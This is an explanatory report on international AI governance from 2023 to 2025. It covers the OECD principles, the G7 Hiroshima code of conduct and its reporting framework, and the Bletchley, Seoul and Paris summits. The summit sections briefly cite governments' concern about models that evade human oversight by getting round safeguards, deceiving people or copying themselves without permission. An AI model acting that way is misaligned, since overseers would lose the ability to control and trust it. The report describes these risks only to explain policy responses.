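# The growth of international AI governance processes, 2023 to 2025

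## What is an international AI governance process, and what existed before 2023?

International AI governance is the work that states do together to set expectations, and occasionally legal duties, for how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it takes place in organisations that governments built for other purposes. These include the United Nations (UN), the Group of Seven (G7, seven large advanced democracies, with the European Union also taking part) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, an economic policy body of mostly wealthy democracies). Between May 2023 and December 2025 governments added a G7 process on advanced AI, a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, a network of government institutes that test AI models, and, at the UN, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue.

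A process is a series of meetings or texts on one subject, run by a convenor, with or without a permanent body supporting it. A venue is any body, summit series, network or forum where states work on AI governance together. An instrument is a text that a venue adopts, such as a declaration, code of conduct, resolution or treaty. For example, the G7 is a venue, the work on generative AI that its leaders ordered at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023 is a process, and the code of conduct that resulted in October is an instrument.

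Venues had already multiplied by October 2023, when Global Partners Digital, in *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), counted more than 50 active international initiatives from nearly as many forums, bodies or other actors. Almost a quarter came from within the UN system.

### How venues and instruments differ

A binding instrument, such as a treaty, creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it, once it enters into force. A non-binding instrument, such as a summit declaration, creates political expectations, so a government that ignores it may damage its reputation but breaks no law. Of the 50-odd initiatives that Global Partners Digital mapped, only the European Union's AI Act and a treaty then under negotiation at the Council of Europe were intended to set binding rules across borders.

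A text's title does not settle whether it is legally binding. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts for developing and codifying international law, is drafting guidance on non-binding agreements. The provisional draft, which Fife (2026) presented in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* as chair of the drafting committee, defines a non-binding agreement as a written one, between states or international organisations, that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The test is what the participants intended. A clause stating that the text is not binding is normally enough, though other provisions may contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers have to weigh all the elements together, case by case, and a heading such as "memorandum of understanding" is only one of them. Non-binding texts can still matter in law, and Fife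 noted that they may count as evidence of how states interpret a treaty they have already joined.

The processes also differ in who can take part. In the UN General Assembly, all 193 member states have a vote and none has a veto. The G7 has a closed membership, and the host of an AI summit decides whom to invite. The OECD falls in between, since non-members can adhere to its AI principles. A small group can usually agree faster and in more detail, but those outside it have no part in writing the rules.

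Venues also differ in how long they last and who does the work between meetings. A standing body continues from year to year, while a one-off meeting produces only a text. The G7 has no secretariat, the permanent staff that prepares papers, keeps records and follows up on promises. Its presidency passes to a different member each year, so a G7 process needs either a willing next president or an outside organisation to continue it. At Hiroshima, the leaders relied on the OECD for this from the first day.

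### How the General Assembly adopts a resolution

The General Assembly has taken up AI repeatedly since March 2024, and its procedure affects how much anyone can infer from the results. One member state, the main sponsor, usually writes the draft. In the plenary, the sponsor normally negotiates informally with other states before tabling the text (formally submitting it under an agenda item). The UN Secretariat then translates the draft into the six official languages and circulates it. Other states can co-sponsor the draft until it is adopted. Co-sponsoring amounts to strong support, according to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a procedural guide for Model UN organisers.

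The Assembly then votes on the text or adopts it by consensus, which means without a vote. Roughly 80% of resolutions pass by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, from the same guide. If a single state asks for a vote, there is no consensus. Either way, the result is a recommendation, because Article 10 of the UN Charter gives the Assembly no power to bind its members on such matters.

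Adoption without a vote therefore shows that no state objected strongly enough to insist on one, not that all 193 governments agree with every paragraph or will act on the text. A government with no strong view may go along because that is easier than voting in favour. One with serious objections may go along because nearly everyone else wants the text, or because forcing a vote would risk the concessions it has already won. Non-sponsors can explain their reservations at the meeting. Those explanations and the list of co-sponsors show more clearly who supported a resolution. The list appears in the meeting record but not in the published resolution.

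In 2005 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, presented a report that criticised the Assembly for passing resolutions reflecting "the lowest common denominator", according to PBS's *What is the UN General Assembly and what does it do*. The UN's own guide defends consensus, arguing that because the Assembly can only recommend, states are more likely to carry out a text they all accepted. Both points can be true, because states agree more easily on a text that asks less of them.

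### What existed before 2023

The OECD adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, on 22 May 2019. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society had prepared the ground in four meetings over the preceding months. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the text has five principles:

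- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The principles are followed by five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. The 42 original signatories were the OECD's 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). There are now 47 adherents.

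In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD text. This brought the principles to major powers that had not signed the original, including China, India and Russia. The OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use its definition of an AI system in their own rules or guidance. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

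A group of governments launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020 to run practical projects with outside experts. Its secretariat was at the OECD, and it has since merged into the OECD's AI work. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) summarises the recommendation's aim as keeping AI from deepening inequality, threatening human rights or fuelling division and violence. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), also a UN agency, was already hosting its AI for Good summits, where companies, experts, UN agencies and governments meet without negotiating rules.

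The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, was negotiating a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. All its members joined the talks. According to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty for signatures*, the talks also included the European Union, observers such as the United States and Japan, and six other countries, among them Australia and Argentina.

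### Why 2023 was the turning point

Governments already had AI principles, and a treaty on the way, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The public immediately took up this form of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request. Six months later, on 20 May 2023, the leaders of the G7 (2023) wrote in their Hiroshima communiqué that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace". They saw a need to "immediately take stock" of generative AI and told their ministers to set up a process for discussing it by the end of the year. AI did not yet have a summit of its own, and the instruction is part of paragraph 38, which also covers quantum technology and the metaverse.

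On 18 July 2023, the United Kingdom convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, called generative AI "a radical advance" that had shocked and impressed him. He noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months and that the technology's own creators were warning of catastrophic and existential risks. He gave three reasons why governing it would be hard: powerful models were already in public hands, software crosses borders leaving almost no trace (unlike nuclear material), and private companies led the field to a degree rarely seen in other strategic technologies. He welcomed calls for a new UN body, with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change among the possible models, and announced an advisory board to study the options.

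The OECD's later edits also suggest that the older texts had a gap. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covered systems that generate content. In May 2024 it added language on disinformation, misuse, and people's ability to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

Alarm about AI explains the timing of this growth better than it explains the number of venues, which was partly a result of rivalry between countries. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, one day after the latest US restrictions on advanced chips, and Global Partners Digital saw the timing as a sign of how geopolitics was shaping AI governance.

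### What governments added, May 2023 to December 2025

By the end of 2025, governments and international organisations had added the following main venues and instruments. Of the texts, only the Council of Europe's treaty is binding.

| Date | Venue or instrument | Convenor | Kind of text | Standing body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hiroshima Process on generative AI | G7, under Japan | Leaders' communiqué | No; a working group |
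| Jul 2023 | First Security Council debate on AI | United Kingdom | None | No |
| Aug 2023 | AI study group | BRICS | Agreement to form the group | Study group |
| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | One government's proposal | No |
| Oct 2023 | High-level Advisory Body on AI | UN Secretary-General | Expert reports | No; final report in Sep 2024 |
| Oct 2023 | Principles and code of conduct for AI developers | G7 | Voluntary code | No |
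| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | United Kingdom | Declaration | No; started an expert report, now the International AI Safety Report |
| Mar 2024 | First General Assembly resolution on AI | UN; United States as main sponsor | Resolution | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | South Korea and United Kingdom | Declaration | No; prepared the institutes' network |
| Jul 2024 | Resolution on AI capacity-building (help for developing countries) | UN; China as main sponsor | Resolution | No |
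| Jul 2024 | Continental AI Strategy | African Union | Regional strategy | No |
| Sep 2024 | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | Treaty | Conference of the parties, once in force |
| Sep 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI | South Korea, with partners | Summit document | No |
| Sep 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly | Annex to the Pact for the Future | No; led to the UN panel and dialogue |
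| Nov 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first meeting | United States | Mission statement | Yes |
| Feb 2025 | Reporting framework for the G7 code | OECD | Voluntary questionnaire | No; OECD staff run it |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit | France and India | Statement | No |
| Jun 2025 | Statement on AI for Prosperity | G7, under Canada | Leaders' statement | No |
| Jul 2025 | Statement on global AI governance | BRICS, under Brazil | Leaders' statement | No |
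| Jul 2025 | World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Proposal | Not until July 2026 |
| Aug 2025 | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI | UN General Assembly | Resolution | Yes, both |
| Dec 2025 | New name for the institutes' network, without the word "safety" | The network's members | Change of name | Existing body |

The Council of Europe adopted its convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* describes it as the first legally binding international instrument on AI. It is not yet in force, because that requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, made up of the European Union and 20 states, including the United Kingdom, the United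 States, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026. Since it is not a member of the Council of Europe, all three of the required member ratifications were still missing.

The convention also lets each party choose how to handle private companies, which build most advanced AI. A party may apply the treaty's principles to them directly or address the risks through other appropriate measures. Norway and the European Union declared that they would apply the principles directly, the EU mainly through its AI Act, while Ukraine declared that it would use other measures.

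Military AI has its own diplomatic track, which dates back to guiding principles on autonomous weapons that states agreed in 2018 and 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits on responsible military AI with a call to action, and the United States issued a separate political declaration. The second REAIM summit produced the Seoul Blueprint in September 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In his 2023 speech, Guterres said he would call on states to agree by 2026 on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war.

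Regional and political groups have also written their own positions. The African Union's strategy came in July 2024, and a continental AI summit in Kigali, Rwanda, issued a declaration in April 2025. BRICS, a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, followed its August 2023 study group with a foreign ministers' declaration in April 2025 and the leaders' statement that July. ITU includes the foreign ministers' declaration in its list of AI initiatives.

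## How did the G7's Hiroshima Process grow into a code of conduct and a reporting system?

G7 ministers took just over five months to turn the Hiroshima communiqué of 20 May 2023 into a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD then spent much of 2024 designing a questionnaire in which companies could describe publicly how they follow the code. It opened the questionnaire in February 2025.

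### From the leaders' mandate to a policy framework

The G7's digital and technology ministers issued a first statement on 7 September 2023. On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two texts for organisations that develop advanced AI: a set of 11 guiding principles, and a code of conduct that turns them into more detailed actions. The leaders also told their ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year, working with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and to consult governments outside the G7, including those of developing countries.

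The ministers agreed on the framework at an online meeting on 1 December. By then they had widened its audience, and Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023) describes guidelines for users of AI as well as developers. The principles now applied to everyone in the AI supply chain, while the code still addressed developers. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* notes that the code builds on policies G7 members already had. This probably helps explain how quickly they agreed, since little in the code was new to them.

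### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse it too. The G7 offered it as guidance to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It has 11 actions, which developers should apply in proportion to the risk:

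1. Identify, assess and reduce risks before release and throughout a system's life. Developers should combine their own tests with independent outside ones, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and document the results. The risks to consider include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias and disinformation.
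2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them. The code suggests paying outsiders who find and responsibly report flaws.
3. Publish a report on every significant new release, covering what the system can and cannot do, which uses are suitable, and what the safety evaluations and red-teaming found.
4. Share information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other companies, governments, researchers and civil society, while protecting intellectual property.
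5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance, risk management and privacy, keep them up to date and train staff to follow them.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders. This includes securing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs in order to run a copy.
7. Help people to recognise AI-generated content, where technically feasible, through watermarks or data showing which service or model produced it. The data need not identify the user.
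8. Prioritise research on safety, security and risks to society, and invest in tools that reduce those risks.
9. Prioritise AI systems that address major global problems such as climate change, health and education, and support digital literacy.
10. Contribute to international technical standards and use them where appropriate, for example in testing and watermarking.
11. Manage the quality of training data to limit harmful bias, and protect personal data and intellectual property, including copyrighted material.

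The code's wording varies in strength. Under the first action, organisations "commit" to pay attention to the listed risks "as appropriate", while under the last two they are mostly "encouraged" to act. Under the code, developers should not build or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights, but they judge for themselves what counts as substantial. The code sets no measured level of danger at which work must stop. Companies addressed such thresholds in separate commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

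### How the OECD became the working secretariat

The G7 had promised in the code to develop proposals for monitoring. Its ministers renewed that promise in the Trento Declaration in March 2024, under Italy's presidency. The G7's digital working group then asked the OECD to design a way to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The OECD drafted a questionnaire with G7 members and outside organisations. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot* describes a trial from 9 July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, including AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and auditing specialists. The OECD presented the results to the G7 on 18 September. Governments settled the final version of the questionnaire in December, and the OECD launched it on 7 February 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal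 Affairs and Communications' *News & Updates*. The launch came just before the Paris summit.

The OECD has in effect been the secretariat of the Hiroshima Process ever since. Its staff collect, publish and analyse the reports and revise the questions, while the G7 governments set the political direction. This has allowed the work to continue as the presidency passed from Japan to Italy, Canada and France. Some people also hold roles in both the OECD and the Hiroshima Process. In July 2025, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to Japan's communications minister, chaired both the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and the group of countries that support the Hiroshima Process (Teramura and Iida, 2025, *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*).

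In 2023 the G7 leaders had named the OECD and GPAI as separate partners. The two combined their AI work in 2024, which left the G7 with one organisation to deal with. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* describes the result as an integrated partnership between GPAI and OECD member countries, under the GPAI name. GPAI's expert centres in Canada, France and Japan still run projects, and the partnership's work programme includes the reporting framework.

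### How a company reports

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can fill in the questionnaire if it comes from a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI principles. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*; HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process. The sections cover:

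- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages risks and secures information
- what it publishes about its systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it funds or carries out
- how its work benefits people and society

The answers are meant to go beyond yes or no, and there is no page limit.

The organisation must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. Before the OECD publishes each submission in full on its website, its staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work. They do not check whether the answers are true or the practices are good, according to the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

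The OECD publishes a page with the names and logos of organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire. It says that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

Companies face no penalty for never reporting, and a vague report breaks no rule if it answers every question. Once a company has reported, the OECD can remove it from the list if it does not file again within a year, ignores a request for more information, gives false information, or acts in a way that contradicts its report. But OECD staff do not verify the answers, so a journalist, researcher or employee would probably have to discover false information or contradictory conduct first.

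### Who filed in 2025, and what the reports contained

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November, and the OECD later put the year's total at 25. Of the 24, Japanese organisations filed nine and American organisations seven. Canada and Germany had two each, and South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania had one each. Three G7 members, the United Kingdom, France and Italy, had none.

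Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 24 organisations that filed reports, but Meta and xAI were not. Eighteen of the 24 had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Bogen and colleagues' table shows that a report's length had little to do with the filer's importance in AI development. Microsoft submitted 60 pages, Anthropic 10, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea 14.

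The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed 20 of the reports. Larger technology companies tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, although the code does not call for them. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools, according to a summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Several participants found that filling in the questionnaire helped their technical, legal and executive teams clarify who was responsible for what.

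Bogen and colleagues, from two US research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, were more critical. They read all 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which companies could answer without explaining how they did it. Most reports did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would let readers judge whether the programmes worked. Some of the best-known developers relied heavily on links to their own policy documents, which they can change at any time.

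Bogen and colleagues disclosed that Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all filed reports, and that one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon Web Services. Their survey respondents were volunteers recruited through professional networks, so the survey cannot show how well known the framework is across the industry. The findings about the reports are easier to trust because anyone can check them against the public reports.

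### The Friends Group

Japan wanted support for the Hiroshima Process beyond the G7, whose seven members could not credibly speak for the rest of the world. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the "spirit" of the process. The group began with 49 countries and regions. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined later that year, and by March 2026 it had 66 members, according to its annual action plan (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). A Partners' Community of companies and international organisations, created in February 2025, had 38 members.

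Governments that join the Friends Group do not have to adopt the code as law or make their companies report. Bogen and colleagues found in January 2026 that organisations from 13 of the group's countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, were not even eligible to report. They recommended opening the framework to all members.

Thirty-four members, about half of the group, attended its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026. The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted it, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The action plan from the meeting includes a World Bank and Japanese training academy for members, workshops on the reporting framework, and a comparison of the code with the AI governance guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The plan's other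 entries mostly list things that companies already do. For example, Autodesk, a design software company, described its existing AI principles and product information it had already published.

### What changed under Canada and France

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025 and put more weight on the economic benefits of AI. The UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) summarises the ministers' December agreement as covering "artificial intelligence (AI) for growth" and a plan to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI.

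The reporting system moved in a similar direction under France's G7 presidency. The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, with a simpler questionnaire intended especially for smaller firms. It distinguishes between companies that develop models, build applications on them or deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also includes questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. G7 ministers commended the revision the next day and announced talks that would include members of the international network of AI safety institutes.

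By the launch of the new questionnaire, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). The 2025 list had no French organisations, but the new one had many, including the model developer Mistral AI, the consultancy Capgemini and the Paris transport operator RATP. Google and Anthropic, which both filed reports in 2025, were not on the list of pledges, though companies can file without pledging. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. Its next full analysis will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

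Adding more small companies makes the system more representative of the AI industry, but gives governments little new information about the few developers whose models worried them in 2023. The G7 returned to those models at an online meeting on 20 October 2026, where digital ministers discussed AI security and the chair issued a statement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the statement raised the option of a high-level expert group.

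### Do public reports make up for the lack of audits?

The main criticism of the Hiroshima system is that companies choose whether to take part, describe their own conduct and face no audit. A careless developer could file a well-written report that looks similar to a careful developer's. Bogen and colleagues warned that readers might come to see the exercise as public relations.

Defenders reply that publication itself puts pressure on companies, because customers, researchers and competitors can compare the answers. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann promoted the framework at its launch as a form of "comparable reporting" (OECD, 2025).

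The first round did not support this argument well. Thirteen of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers. The OECD acknowledged that comparability was "sometimes limited". Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honest companies and discourage participation. They may be right, but a company has less reason to improve if readers cannot tell which practices are better.

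Version 2.0 addresses part of the criticism by combining tick-boxes with written explanations in several questions, so the OECD can now count how many organisations claim to follow a practice. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), for example, shows that 26 of the 31 reporting organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those report specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model. Governments and customers can learn something from that gap, although the figures count only what companies chose to report.

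The reports may also be useful alongside binding law. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. Ségerie and Salter report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026) that 80% of the questions concern matters covered by the EU rules. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with the rules, which is a little under half of all the questions. A company can therefore reuse some of its EU paperwork and publish information that it might otherwise give only to regulators.

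Bogen and colleagues proposed that companies state which parts of their reports an outsider had checked, who did it, when, and what they found. This would not make audits compulsory. The OECD did not include the proposal among the main changes it announced for version 2.0.

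## What did the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits agree, and how did their purpose change?

The United Kingdom opened the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders published their code of conduct for AI developers. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended and mainly discussed the safety of frontier AI. Later summits had broader agendas and new names. South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The series has no permanent staff, so each host has a large say in its summit's purpose.

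### Bletchley Park, November 2023

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses the term for the most advanced general-purpose models and some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. The governments wrote that harm could come from people misusing these models or from the models not acting as people intend. They added that the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

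Their promises were modest by comparison. The governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. They said the developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, especially through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024, the only date they set themselves.

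The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. New Zealand joined in October 2024. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the agreement a landmark because the world's greatest AI powers had agreed that understanding the risks was urgent.

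China was not part of the more practical agreement the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, along with companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results with other countries when it was safe. The UK contributed by launching its AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests.

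The UK government described the plan as a move away from relying on companies alone to judge whether their models are safe. But the plan was a statement by the British chair, and it set no rule for what would happen if a model failed a test. A government that found a dangerous capability would have needed its own laws, or the company's cooperation, to delay the release.

Some participants wanted to go much further. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records several proposals that they agreed to take up again at the next summits:

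- giving voluntary commitments a legal basis in due course
- making developers prove in some circumstances that a model is safe before they deploy it
- letting governments test models early in training
- setting limits on how often a model may fail or behave unexpectedly
- requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure

The discussions at Bletchley also covered bias, election interference and the difficulties facing developing countries with little access to the technology. The UK and its partners announced an £80 million programme to work with institutions across Africa to support responsible AI. Participants also agreed to support an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

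### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists separate texts for leaders and ministers. Companies also made their own commitments.

| Text | Date | Who signed | Did China sign? |
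|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies, later 20 organisations | Not open to governments; the Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | No |

The leaders' declaration came from the same ten countries that had joined the Bletchley testing plan: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". In it, the leaders supported the G7 code and the creation of more AI safety institutes, and they attached a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science.

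The ministers were more specific about the dangers. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, with the "ambition" of developing proposals before the Paris summit. The Paris statement, issued nine months later, contains no such thresholds.

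Chinese officials took part in the ministers' discussions in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China is not on the list of signatories, and the document gives no reason for its absence. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, are also missing, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. Absence from the list does not always mean opposition, since the EU's signature covered Ireland at least indirectly.

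### What companies promised about risk thresholds

The companies' commitments went further than the governments' texts because they included a promise to stop in some circumstances. The first 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

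In the commitments, a threshold is the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. A company might, for example, set one at the point where a model could give a person with no scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has companies work through these steps:

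1. Assess a frontier model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds, explain how they were chosen, and give specific examples of intolerable risk.
3. Describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or better protecting its weights.
4. Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold. The company continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

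Each company also promised that, before the summit in France, it would publish a safety framework covering severe risks. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, but the company sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. Companies take advice from their home governments only "as appropriate". They may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more detail with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. They may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

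The British press release quotes many supporters and no critics, but some supporters set conditions. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

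### How far companies kept the commitments

More companies joined before the deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an expanded list on 7 February 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counted 20 signatories, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

The companies that published frameworks generally included the parts they had promised. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, compared these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient, and planned evaluations during training and before and after deployment. On accountability, it found that companies said they intended to explore oversight by boards or outside parties, which is weaker than promising to submit to it.

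A later review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), was much less favourable about the quality of the frameworks. It scored those of twelve developers. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use somewhere in the group would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors. The scores measure frameworks against criteria the reviewers chose, so a low score does not show that a company broke its Seoul commitments.

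The reviewers also found commitments so vague that outsiders could not easily predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its promises. This undermines the public scrutiny that Garfinkel had hoped for. The review covered twelve developers, so at least eight of the 20 signatories were outside it, but their absence does not show whether they had published anything.

The available figures therefore show only that at least a dozen developers produced the kind of document that the commitments called for. It is much harder to tell from a framework, especially a vaguely worded one, whether a developer would stop work on a valuable model.

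### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. Its main text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers only civilian uses of AI. The signatories agreed on six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
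- keeping AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that benefit workers and sustainable growth
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The Paris statement covers safety in one short paragraph near the end. In it, the signatories praised the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to continue addressing AI's risks to information integrity. They did not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

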